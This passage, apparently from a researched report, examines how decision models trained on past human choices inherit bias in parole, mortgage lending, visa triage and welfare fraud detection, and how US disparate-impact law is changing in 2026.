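An agency with a low grant rate would need to be careful about which decisions it listed for review. If a certain kind of candidate has a 20 per cent chance of parole, each refusal scores 0.2 and each grant 0.8. At a board that refuses most people, grants would therefore tend to fill the top of the list, and review could make the board even stricter. Listing only refusals would avoid this, and in California it would also balance the attention the governor already gives to grants.

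### What a prediction of 0.95 means

Laqueur and Copus interpret the degree of error as the share of judges who would disagree with a decision. This interpretation holds only if the file contains everything that matters to the case.

Models trained on the files of two asylum offices, each with 20 officers, could both predict a 0.95 chance of success for the same kind of claim, but for different reasons. In the first office, 19 officers grant every such claim and the other refuses them all, so 95 per cent of the officers would disagree with any refusal. In the second, the officers agree about every case, but one applicant in 20 gives a contradictory account at interview, and every officer would refuse that person. The file does not record the contradiction, so reviewers who read only the file might overturn correct refusals.

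An agency that assigns cases at random can tell which office it resembles by checking whether all the refusals come from one officer, as at the first, or are spread evenly among officers, as at the second. Hong's finding suggests that California's board is at least partly like the first.

Recording more facts narrows the problem, but it matters who records them. Bell and colleagues want software to extract about 50 facts from each transcript, rather than have commissioners enter them on a form. They describe a commissioner who refused parole and gave as one reason that the candidate disputed part of the offence. At a later hearing, the candidate gave the same account, but another commissioner granted parole and said the candidate did not dispute that part. If the first commissioner had recorded the dispute on a form as a fact, it would have raised a model's predicted chance of refusal, and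 the refusal would have looked normal.

### A prejudice that the whole board shares

Laqueur and Copus write that "a decision is made in error if most judges would think it is". They acknowledge that minority views about what counts as an error matter to the progress of justice, but say that appeals exist to enforce the consensus. Under this definition, a decision that reflects a prejudice shared by most of the board does not count as an error.

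Suppose 100 white and 100 Black candidates have equally strong files, and commissioners release 80 of the white candidates and 30 of the Black candidates. The refusals of the other 20 white and 70 Black candidates get the following scores.

| How the model makes its prediction | Refused white candidate | Refused Black candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race, or facts that reveal it | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Has no information about race | 0.55 | 0.55 |
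| Uses race, but treats everyone as white | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A model that uses race sends the 20 white candidates for review first, and a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude all 70 Black candidates. If a commissioner released a Black candidate, that decision would score 0.7 and look like a mistake. A model with no information about race gives all 90 refusals the same score, so most of the people reviewed are Black.

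Laqueur and Copus suggest leaving some facts out of the model, but race is not one of them, and they would let the model use any other fact that helps it predict. Even if race were left out, real files would contain proxies for it. Bell and colleagues suggest something like the bottom row of the table. Their tool would check the cases of all Black candidates and flag those in which it would have predicted a different decision for an otherwise identical candidate who was not Black.

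They also warn that a tool can get worse with use. If it learns from which flagged decisions reviewers reverse, but rarely flags Black candidates' cases, it will get little feedback that such cases are worth flagging. They therefore propose publishing an analysis of what influences the board's decisions alongside any list of unusual cases. In California, such an analysis might well find a racial gap. *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021), a study of more than 700 hearings, found that Black candidates were less likely than white ones to get parole, although Bell and colleagues note that earlier studies had mixed results.

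Facts that matter in only a few cases pose a similar difficulty, because a tool that learns from reversals will concentrate on facts that matter in many. Bell and colleagues propose periodically giving reviewers a random set of decisions along with the flagged ones. If the reviewers reverse more of the random decisions than of the flagged ones, the tool needs fixing. This check would reveal a tool that is bad at finding decisions the reviewers dislike, but not a prejudice that the reviewers share with the board.

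### New York's parole board compared with what happened afterwards

In 2011 New York's legislature told the state parole board to base its decisions mainly on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. Critics said the board kept refusing people parole because of the seriousness of their original crimes. If most of its members did this, outlier review would miss it, since each refusal would fit the pattern. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) used an outcome model instead.

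Between 2012 and 2015, 19,713 people had hearings. Laqueur and Copus trained the model on the 4,168 men in their sample whom the board released. It used 91 facts about each man to predict whether police would arrest him within three years, for any offence or for a violent felony. The researchers then ranked everyone by predicted risk and estimated what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk people first. They found that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing either arrest rate, or released the same number of people and roughly halved both arrest rates. It could have done either while eliminating racial disparities in release.

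These estimates face the selective labels problem, because the people the board refused may have been riskier than their files suggested. The data did not identify the commissioners, so Laqueur and Copus could not start from the most lenient ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with bail judges. Instead, they checked the model on 6,784 people whom the board had refused and who later left prison when their sentences ended. Its predictions were accurate for arrests overall and slightly too low for violent crime. They also checked it on 1,998 people released in 2017, when the release rate had risen from an average of 20 per cent to 31 per cent. Those predictions were accurate for violent crime and slightly too low for other arrests. Finally, they recalculated the results on the assumption that refused candidates were twice as risky as predicted, and found that the board could still have more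 than doubled its releases.

This is strong evidence that the board was not releasing people in order of risk. Whether it was wrong depends partly on what parole is for. New York's board may also consider aims such as retribution, and Laqueur and Copus say that, to the extent it does, their figures measure harm from the law as well as from the board's decisions. They do not recommend using their model to decide parole.

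### Measuring bias with a few careful decisions

An asylum office has nothing like an arrest record to show which of its refusals were mistaken, but it could pay a panel of experienced people to decide a few hundred cases slowly and carefully. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) shows how to combine a small set of trusted decisions with a decision model to measure an official's bias.

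They train the model on the official's past decisions, expecting it to copy any bias in them. Because training can introduce further bias, they adjust the model so that its departures from the official's decisions do not affect one group more than another. They then run it on the panel's cases. If it refuses 40 per cent of the Black applicants whom the panel would accept and 20 per cent of the white ones, the difference is an estimate of the official's bias. The panel does not need to have seen any of the official's cases, so the method takes less work than re-examining each official's decisions.

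Dong and colleagues found that this did at least as well as the alternatives they tested. They reject using the majority view of many officials as the correct answer because the majority may share a prejudice, which outlier review would also miss. Their own method is also vulnerable to prejudice shared by its panel, so they recommend choosing the panel's members and working conditions to reduce bias, for example by giving them more time and a better way to deliberate.

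### The risk of lock-in

Even a model that accurately describes today's consensus can become a problem when that consensus changes. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, argues that turning rules and procedures into algorithms gives them "a new kind of permanency". Courts that follow precedent are already slow to change, and in her view algorithms make change harder still. She sees this risk even where people and machines decide together, as in an Estonian plan to have software decide claims of up to €7,000, with a right of appeal to a human judge.

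In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to change what people value in a court. They distinguish equitable justice, in which a judge uses moral discretion, from codified justice, in which a court applies standard rules. They expect AI to encourage a move towards codified justice because it is efficient and appears impartial, and they expect that move to make AI more attractive.

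Laqueur and Copus reply that outlier review is largely immune to lock-in. People still make every decision, so their views can change freely, and if the agency trains the model on current decisions, its predictions will change too. This addresses Crootof's concern better than Re and Solow-Niederman's, because if working with AI changes what officials value, a model retrained on their decisions will reproduce that change.

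The reply also assumes that the predictions do not influence the officials. A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose a board has been releasing a share D₀ of some kind of candidate, and its members now think that the right share is n. Each year the agency retrains the model on the previous year's decisions, so the prediction is last year's release rate. If officials give weight w to the prediction and 1 − w to their own view, the release rate in year t is

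Dₜ = w·Dₜ₋₁ + (1 − w)·n,

and therefore

Dₜ − n = wᵗ(D₀ − n).

Each year, the gap between practice and the new norm shrinks to w times its previous size. If w is 0.8 and the board wants to raise its release rate from 20 to 60 per cent, it releases 28 per cent in the first year and about 47 per cent in the fifth, which still leaves about a third of the original gap.

Agencies usually train on more than one year of data, which slows the change. The table shows how much of the gap remains after five years.

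| Weight on the prediction, w | Retrained yearly on last year's decisions | Retrained yearly on the last five years' decisions | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 64% | 80% |

If the agency never retrains the model, it holds back change permanently. Retraining fixes this, as Laqueur and Copus say. But a large archive of past decisions, though it makes the model more accurate while norms are stable, also makes it hold back change more when norms shift.

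Under outlier review, officials don't see a prediction before they decide, so w could be close to zero. It would rise if commissioners learned which decisions tend to be reviewed and began to avoid them. At first, most reviews would be of reformers' decisions. Suppose a board has been releasing 5 per cent of a certain group, and a fifth of its commissioners start to release everyone in it. The overall rate rises to 24 per cent, so each grant scores 0.76 and each refusal 0.24. Grants rank above refusals on the list until nearly half the commissioners have changed their minds, and after that refusals rank higher. Reviewers who agree with the reformers can uphold their decisions. Laqueur and Copus would train the model on officials' initial decisions, so even grants that reviewers reverse would help to shift its predictions.

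### How much people defer, and whether lock-in can be permanent

Evidence on deference comes from other settings and varies widely. In Cowgill's hiring experiment, screeners agreed with 60 per cent of the algorithm's approvals when they didn't know about them and 85 per cent when they did. If screeners either adopted the algorithm's answer or judged independently, they adopted it in about 63 per cent of cases. With w at 0.63 and yearly retraining on the latest decisions, about a tenth of a gap would remain after five years. The bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied often overrode their algorithm, which suggests a lower weight.

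In the yearly model, the gap eventually closes whenever w is below 1, because officials keep giving the same weight to their own view. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions in which the gap never closes. In its model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes repeated measurements with random errors and tells the AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice.

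Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

confidence feeds on itself and grows exponentially, while real evidence arrives only at a steady rate. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and the group settles on a false answer. Below the threshold, it finds the right one. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in, and a board of 20 commissioners would need about 0.23. A board that remembers that the model learned from its own decisions could avoid the trap by discounting the prediction.

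Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions taken from an online debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that in fact summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that language models can converge in this way, but the simulation left out the new evidence that parole commissioners hear at every hearing.

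For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. This variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. On each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, the trend turned downwards. Qiu and colleagues regard this as early evidence, since something else may have changed on those dates. A narrower range of concepts also does not by itself show lock-in, because users can write about fewer things without becoming more attached to an old belief.

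## Mortgage lending after redlining

Old decisions can also persist by changing the facts that later officials record. In the 1930s, US housing officials kept mortgage credit out of the neighbourhoods where most Black city residents lived, a practice now called redlining. No lender today trains a model on files from the 1930s, but recent mortgage files contain house values, savings and addresses, all of which redlining probably affected.

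### What two federal agencies did

Two new federal agencies reshaped mortgage lending during the Depression. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) bought struggling borrowers' mortgages and refinanced them on easier terms. By 1936 it had bought a tenth of all non-farm mortgages in the country, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021). HOLC also graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk, from A (green on its maps) to D (red).

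The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured private lenders against default, which made them willing to offer larger loans over longer periods. Its 1938 *Underwriting Manual* told valuers to treat racial mixing as a threat to house prices and recommended deed restrictions to keep other races out.

Economists disagree about which agency did the harm. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, blame the maps. They compared neighbourhoods on either side of HOLC's lines. HOLC tended to draw its lines where neighbourhoods already differed, so the researchers looked for other boundaries with similar earlier differences but no HOLC line, and checked whether the gap grew more where there was a line. Because HOLC mapped only cities above a certain population, they also compared cities just above and just below that cutoff.

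Both methods suggest that the maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents in later decades and increased racial segregation. A summary of the research, *Long Term Effects of the 1930s HOLC Redlining Maps*, covers 149 cities and includes a rough estimate that redlining could account for 40 to 50 per cent of the gap in house values between the neighbourhoods compared.

Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, blame the FHA for redlining. They used mortgage records from Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro to study where HOLC and the FHA were active. HOLC lent widely in poor neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners, but the FHA, from its beginning, did not insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived. The FHA judged neighbourhoods using block-level data collected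 by the census and by relief programmes. It was already excluding these neighbourhoods before HOLC drew its maps, and the pattern hardly changed afterwards.

If the FHA avoided the neighbourhoods that HOLC coloured red, a comparison across HOLC's lines could pick up harm the FHA caused. The FHA's actions are a harder way to explain differences between cities, because it worked in cities of all sizes, but relatively few cities were close to the size cut-off. There is direct evidence that the FHA excluded Black neighbourhoods, but the evidence that the maps did further damage depends on how well the comparison boundaries match.

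Fishback, LaVoice, Shertzer and Walsh estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-graded zones. Most of those households already lived in economically distressed areas, partly because of earlier discrimination. NBER describes the maps as locking in existing segregation rather than creating it. A surveyor who graded only on economic conditions would still have given most Black neighbourhoods a D, and a model that predicts default can likewise rate Black neighbourhoods as high-risk today.

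### How those decisions reach a present-day model

Redlining's bias can reach a model most directly through loan officers' approvals and refusals. Officers who learned to lend under the FHA's rules may have kept avoiding Black neighbourhoods after the rules changed, and taught their successors to do the same. A model trained on past loan decisions would learn whatever remains of that habit.

Redlining also affected later generations through property and inheritance. Without FHA insurance, lenders asked for larger deposits and quicker repayment, so fewer families could buy in a redlined neighbourhood. Weaker demand held prices down, so families who owned homes there had less to leave to their children. In *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, Aaronson, Hartley and colleagues (2023) linked children in the 1940 census to tax records from the 1970s and to the 2000 census.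 Children from the lower-graded side of a boundary on the maps later had less education and lower incomes than those from the higher-graded side.

Suppose two families with the same income each want to buy a $300,000 house today. One has a $60,000 down payment from grandparents who sold a house, and the other has saved $15,000. At 6 per cent interest over 30 years, the first family pays about $1,440 a month and the second about $1,710. If house prices soon fall by 10 per cent, the second family owes more than its house is worth. A model trained with missed repayments as its label will rate the second family as riskier, and that rating will probably be correct. Nobody at the bank has treated the families differently, so removing bias from the bank's records or choosing another label would not remove the gap in their ratings.

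Such differences in wealth remain large. The gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960, according to the press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center, which issued the release, has lawyers involved in the case.

Addresses are the remaining way for a model to inherit the bias. Redlining increased segregation, which made a neighbourhood a better proxy for race. In the invented benefits office, nine in ten foreign-born applicants lived in the south of the city, and the model refused everyone there. If only six in ten had lived in the south, along with four in ten native-born applicants, the model would have given southern applicants a score of about 52 per cent and northern ones about 57. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, it would then have approved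 everyone, even though the caseworkers were just as biased.

These influences affect a decision model and a default model differently.

| What happened in the past | Model of officers' decisions | Model of default |
|---|---|---|
| Officers held Black applicants to a higher standard | Copies the standard, if the file reveals race | May underestimate Black applicants' risk, because those approved were safer than their files suggest |
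| Black families inherited less wealth | Scores them lower, as officers would | Scores them lower as far as wealth predicts default |
| Lenders avoided certain neighbourhoods | Copies the avoidance | Uses the neighbourhood only if it predicts default |
| Minority borrowers got worse loan terms | Unaffected, if the label is approval | Records the resulting defaults as the borrowers' risk |

The first row shows the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe, and the last shows an effect that works against it. A borrower with an expensive loan is more likely to miss payments than the same borrower with a cheap one, and a model without data on the loan's terms will attribute the difference to the borrower. Rouzer cites a figure from a 2006 study that Black women were 256 per cent more likely than white men to get subprime loans, which are expensive loans for people whom lenders consider risky.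 Defaults on such loans could still have entered the data for models built in the following decade.

### What the Boston study found in the denials

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most US lenders to report each application, the applicant's race and the decision. For years these reports left out credit history and debts, so lenders could say that the missing information explained the racial gap in refusals. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tested this by asking local lenders for 38 more facts about applications made in 1990.

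Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) reported in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* that lenders had refused 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent of white ones. When the researchers accounted for the additional facts, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to about eight. Critics argued that the data contained errors and still omitted other relevant facts, though later re-analyses mostly found that a gap remained.

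The study also shows how much what a model learns depends on the applicant information in its training data. A model trained on the original reports, with race included, could learn most of the 18-point gap, because race would partly stand in for credit history. If it were also trained on the extra facts, it would learn a gap closer to eight points. Rouzer cites a report by New York's attorney general that lenders still refused applicants of colour more often in 2023, regardless of credit score, income or loan size.

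### Lenders that use algorithms

Removing the loan officer doesn't necessarily remove the gap. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared online lenders that use algorithms with traditional lenders. They studied loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that take on the risk of default and charge a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Credit risk therefore gives the lender no reason to charge one borrower more than another who pays the same fee.

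In the 2019 version of the study, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest than comparable white borrowers on loans to buy a house, and 0.036 points more when refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, the first gap adds about $240 a year. Online lenders' gaps were about 40 per cent smaller, and the study found no discrimination in whom they approved. In the version published in 2022, online lenders' gaps in interest rates were about the same as other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on FHA-insured loans.

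The researchers suggest that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around or who have fewer lenders nearby. A pricing algorithm may therefore learn what a customer will accept, which is a different label from an officer's decision or the customer's repayment. An algorithm that approves people evenly could still set uneven prices.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) trained a traditional logistic regression and a more flexible machine-learning model to predict default, using data on millions of US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. The flexible model predicted default better, but compared with the logistic regression, it lowered the estimated risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of white borrowers. In a simulated market, lenders using the flexible model approved slightly more people, and approval rates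 differed slightly less between groups, but interest rates differed more.

The flexible model could have widened the gap in rates by inferring borrowers' race from other facts, or by fitting more complicated links between those facts and default. For example, a small deposit might be especially risky for someone with a low income. To separate these two explanations, the researchers added borrowers' race to the simpler model and measured how much this closed the difference between the models. They concluded that the more complicated links mattered more. Deleting proxies for race would therefore do little to reduce most of this gap, which may instead reflect differences in wealth and income that redlining helped to create.

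The study has the usual selective-labels problem because it covers only loans that lenders granted. Bias reversal may therefore have made minority applicants look safer than they were.

### Language models as loan officers

A bank can paste an application into a language model's prompt and ask for a decision without training it on any lender's files, because the model has already learned from a vast quantity of text. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving one of three credit scores. They kept everything else the same, as Collier did when he changed two answers on an applicant's record at St George's.

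Bowen and colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which approved white applicants 8.5 per cent more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. At a low credit score of 640, the model approved about 95 per cent of white applicants and under 80 per cent of Black applicants. Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. The model also recommended higher interest rates for them. Bowen and colleagues found similar gaps in several generations of models from three companies.

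The researchers then added an instruction to make the decision without bias. The gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates shrank by more than half. Adding an instruction is easier than retraining a decision model, but the prompt in this experiment stated the applicant's race, so the model had one explicit fact to disregard.

A newer experiment, *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), varied the neighbourhood instead. It used real applications from five states, all refused by lenders in 2023, to make 8,373 matched pairs. The two applications in each pair had the same finances, but one placed the applicant in a census tract where most residents belonged to minorities and the other in a similar tract where most were white. Three of the four models tested refused significantly more applications from the minority tracts, by up to 20.6 percentage points. An instruction to ignore race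 might help less here, because a lender can have legitimate reasons to consider a property's location.

Lenders had already refused every application in the experiment, so the 20.6-point figure describes weak applications, not typical ones. Bowen and colleagues also found the largest gaps among riskier applicants. The models were small, with seven or eight billion adjustable weights, and at least three dated from 2024. Larger or newer models may behave differently.

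The two experiments gave different results on how closely language models follow lenders. Bowen and colleagues found that the models' recommendations correlated strongly with lenders' real decisions, even though nobody had trained the models on those decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, the models also had to choose a reason for each refusal, such as too much debt or a poor credit history. Their reasons matched the lenders' badly, and often slightly worse for the versions set in minority tracts. Both results can be true because most underwriters would approve a strong application and refuse a hopeless one, whatever their reasoning. But the mismatch in reasons suggests that the models did not simply inherit these lenders' bias, and they may have learned to associate race with risk from other text.

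### US law on unequal effects

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a rule that is neutral in form but disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. In a typical disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows the unequal effect, and the lender then shows that the rule serves a legitimate purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful rule would serve that purpose equally well.

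The distinction matters for models. The points for race at St George's were disparate treatment. But if a model learns to penalise a neighbourhood because doing so helps it match past refusals, there may be no intention to prove. A disparate impact claim requires proof only of the results. A lender would find it easier to defend a model trained to predict defaults against such a claim than one trained on past decisions, because it can show that the scores predict repayment. High agreement with past loan officers is a weaker justification if those officers were biased.

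Two federal anti-discrimination laws cover mortgages. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to all kinds of credit. For almost 50 years, the regulation under the credit act, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". Its official commentary said that people could use the test to challenge neutral factors in credit-scoring systems.

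In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes most of the rules under the credit act, then removed the effects test and the comment on credit scoring. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and also restricts special credit programmes that for-profit lenders run for disadvantaged groups. These programmes are one of the few ways a lender can offset a gap in inherited wealth that an accurate default model would reproduce.

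The CFPB's main argument is that the credit act's wording does not cover disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does, and said that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB argues that the credit act contains no such text, because it only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Opponents reply that the Court has accepted similar wording in other laws, and they cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB accepts that the report supports its opponents but gives more weight to the act's text.

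The practical effects of the effects test are also in dispute. The CFPB fears that lenders will take race into account to avoid being sued, and that uncertainty will discourage them from trying new methods. Some ways of narrowing a model's racial gap do require using race, including the limits that Kleinberg and colleagues put on their bail model, but others don't. Removing juvenile probation data from the Allegheny tool barely changed its accuracy, and a court could ask a lender to try similar changes.

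A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can turn away good customers for years without noticing. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of the rule, that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone who will repay. Supporters also note that a lender who deliberately uses a proxy for race still breaks the law, but that doesn't cover a proxy that a model learns without the lender intending it. Many of the rule's opponents told the CFPB that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt AI, and the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) makes the same point about lenders' algorithms.

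For mortgages, the change has limited effect so far because the Fair Housing Act still applies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects on credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business lending. State laws that recognise disparate impact also remain in force. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of 14 states said in September 2026 they would keep enforcing civil rights protections.

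In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed withdrawing its Fair Housing Act rule on how to prove disparate impact and who has to prove what. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), HUD does not call disparate-impact claims invalid and would leave the test to the courts. In August, HUD also proposed ending disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive its funding, after the Justice Department made a similar change in December 2025. HUD argues that the threat of liability pushes organisations into racial balancing, which the Constitution forbids in most circumstances.

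Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts in October. The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. It thinks the court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

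## Caseworkers' decisions in visa triage and welfare checks

Some public agencies have trained models on their caseworkers' files but given them a narrower job than a lender's model, which can both approve and refuse people. Canada lets its visa model approve applicants but not refuse them, while Rotterdam and Amsterdam used models to choose which welfare claimants to investigate. Either kind of model can pick up bias from old files. In Canada, that bias can make an applicant miss a faster approval, but in Rotterdam it could lead to a home visit from a fraud investigator.

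### Canada's visa model

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada first tried its model in 2017 on online visitor-visa applications from China. In 2018 it extended the model to all such applications from China and tested it in India, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on files released under access-to-information law. In January 2022 the department added a third model for the rest of the world. This kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications, according to redim.ca's *7 million applications and 4 million emails*, a summary of the department's AI strategy.

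Two sets of rules sort the applications. Experienced officers wrote one set to pick out complex cases. Software derived the other from applications that officers had already decided, by testing millions of combinations of facts about applicants and keeping those that consistently went with approval or refusal. The second set is a decision model because its label is the officer's decision. It is a decision tree, which sorts each application through a series of either-or questions into a group of similar past cases.

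If an application counts as routine, the system approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then does the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the approval. Officers fully review all other applications. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives an example of routine cases: certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. An earlier approval therefore makes the next one quicker, but someone whom an officer once wrongly refused doesn't benefit from this faster processing.

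### Why the model may not refuse anyone

The department's internal guide to automation says the department should prefer the least risky approaches because its decisions significantly affect people's lives. Tao, an immigration lawyer who has campaigned for more openness about these systems, quotes the guide in the thesis *Fair process* (2025). A refusal also needs reasons, and New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites a Supreme Court ruling that a reasonable decision must respond to the evidence. Telling applicants that officers had usually refused people like them would hardly be enough.

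Automating only approvals also helped the system get a fairly low official impact rating. Canadian agencies must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, that rates each automated system's impact from 1 to 4. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the assessment of the system for overseas visitor visas. IRCC rated the system at level 2, meaning its effects are moderate and reversible. It said the system would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it automates only approvals. Agencies complete the assessments themselves, and Tao found that no federal department had ever rated its own project as high impact.

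### What the department tested for bias

The assessment says IRCC has documented procedures for testing bias and analysing effects by gender and other characteristics, but many of these documents are not public. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the model in 2018, and Tao reports that IRCC released the review only in January 2025. The review mainly covers modelling methods. The reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency and suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

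IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says the department checks that its tools' results are consistent with those of a full human review. A model that copies officers' bias will pass this kind of test, which St George's also relied on in 1979. The department's other safeguards are better suited to finding bias. Lawyers, policy staff, officers and data analysts review every rule, and the system cannot change its rules without approval. Since the rules are if-then statements, a reviewer could notice one that singled out a nationality, though one that used a proxy would be harder to spot.

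There is some evidence that Canadian officers' decisions have been biased. In 2022 a parliamentary committee examined why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27 per cent among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Those figures are for study permits rather than visitor visas, and the department sorts study permit applications with rules that officers wrote themselves. But if visitor visa officers had a similar bias, the software would find fewer combinations of facts that reliably led to approval for these applicants, so more of them would have to wait for a full review. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has checked whether the triage system produces uneven results.

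### The British streaming tool

Starting in 2015, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate each visa application red, amber or green by how risky the applicant seemed. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, said that the tool deliberately discriminated by nationality, according to EIN, an immigration-law news service. If so, the tool was closer to the St George's program than to Canada's model, because somebody had decided that nationality should count.

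JCWI and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, asked for a judicial review, arguing that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review*, 2020). Their barristers' chambers added that the tool encouraged confirmation bias, because officials relied on its ratings when making decisions (Monckton Chambers, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, 2020). According to Canada's assessment, its officers don't see the system's analysis, which should reduce this risk.

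The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before any court had ruled on it. It denied that the tool was racially discriminatory but promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. JCWI's legal policy director said the tool had taken decades of discriminatory practice, such as targeting particular nationalities for immigration raids, and turned it into software.

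If a nationality's past refusals count towards its risk, and a red rating makes officials more likely to refuse, each year's refusals help keep its rating red the next year. Removing nationality might not end this. While the Home Office worked on the redesign, it sorted most applications by facts about the individual, such as previous travel, according to HuffPost UK. People whose nationality had made visas hard to get would have travelled less, so their travel history could act as a proxy for nationality.

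### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Each year the city selected, on average, about 1,000 people with the highest scores for investigation. Some only had to show documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) explains how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code from the city, which also disclosed the training data by mistake.

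The model trained on records of about 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated. The label was whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, such as failing to report a change in income or living situation. The city had chosen some of these people at random and others after anonymous tips. It had also run "theme investigations" of whole groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Later versions of the model trained on records of people whom earlier versions had selected.

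These methods could distort the scores even if every investigator was fair. Suppose 20 per cent of both men and women have broken a rule. The city investigates women mainly after tips, which are often right, and finds a breach in half the cases. It investigates men by checking whole neighbourhoods, and finds a breach in 20 per cent. A model trained on these cases would rate women as two and a half times as risky as men. As with bias reversal in police searches, the group that officials check indiscriminately looks less risky.

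The training data were unlike the city's welfare population. Investigators had found a breach in about half the cases, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than any other variable, and younger people got higher scores.

Some of the model's 315 inputs were caseworkers' opinions, such as comments on people's appearance and attitude and estimates of how long someone would need to find a job. New York's bail model had no access to impressions like these, which was probably an advantage. In Rotterdam, caseworkers tended to leave the "attitude" field blank for people who spoke little Dutch, and the missing comment slightly raised the risk score of a typical migrant worker.

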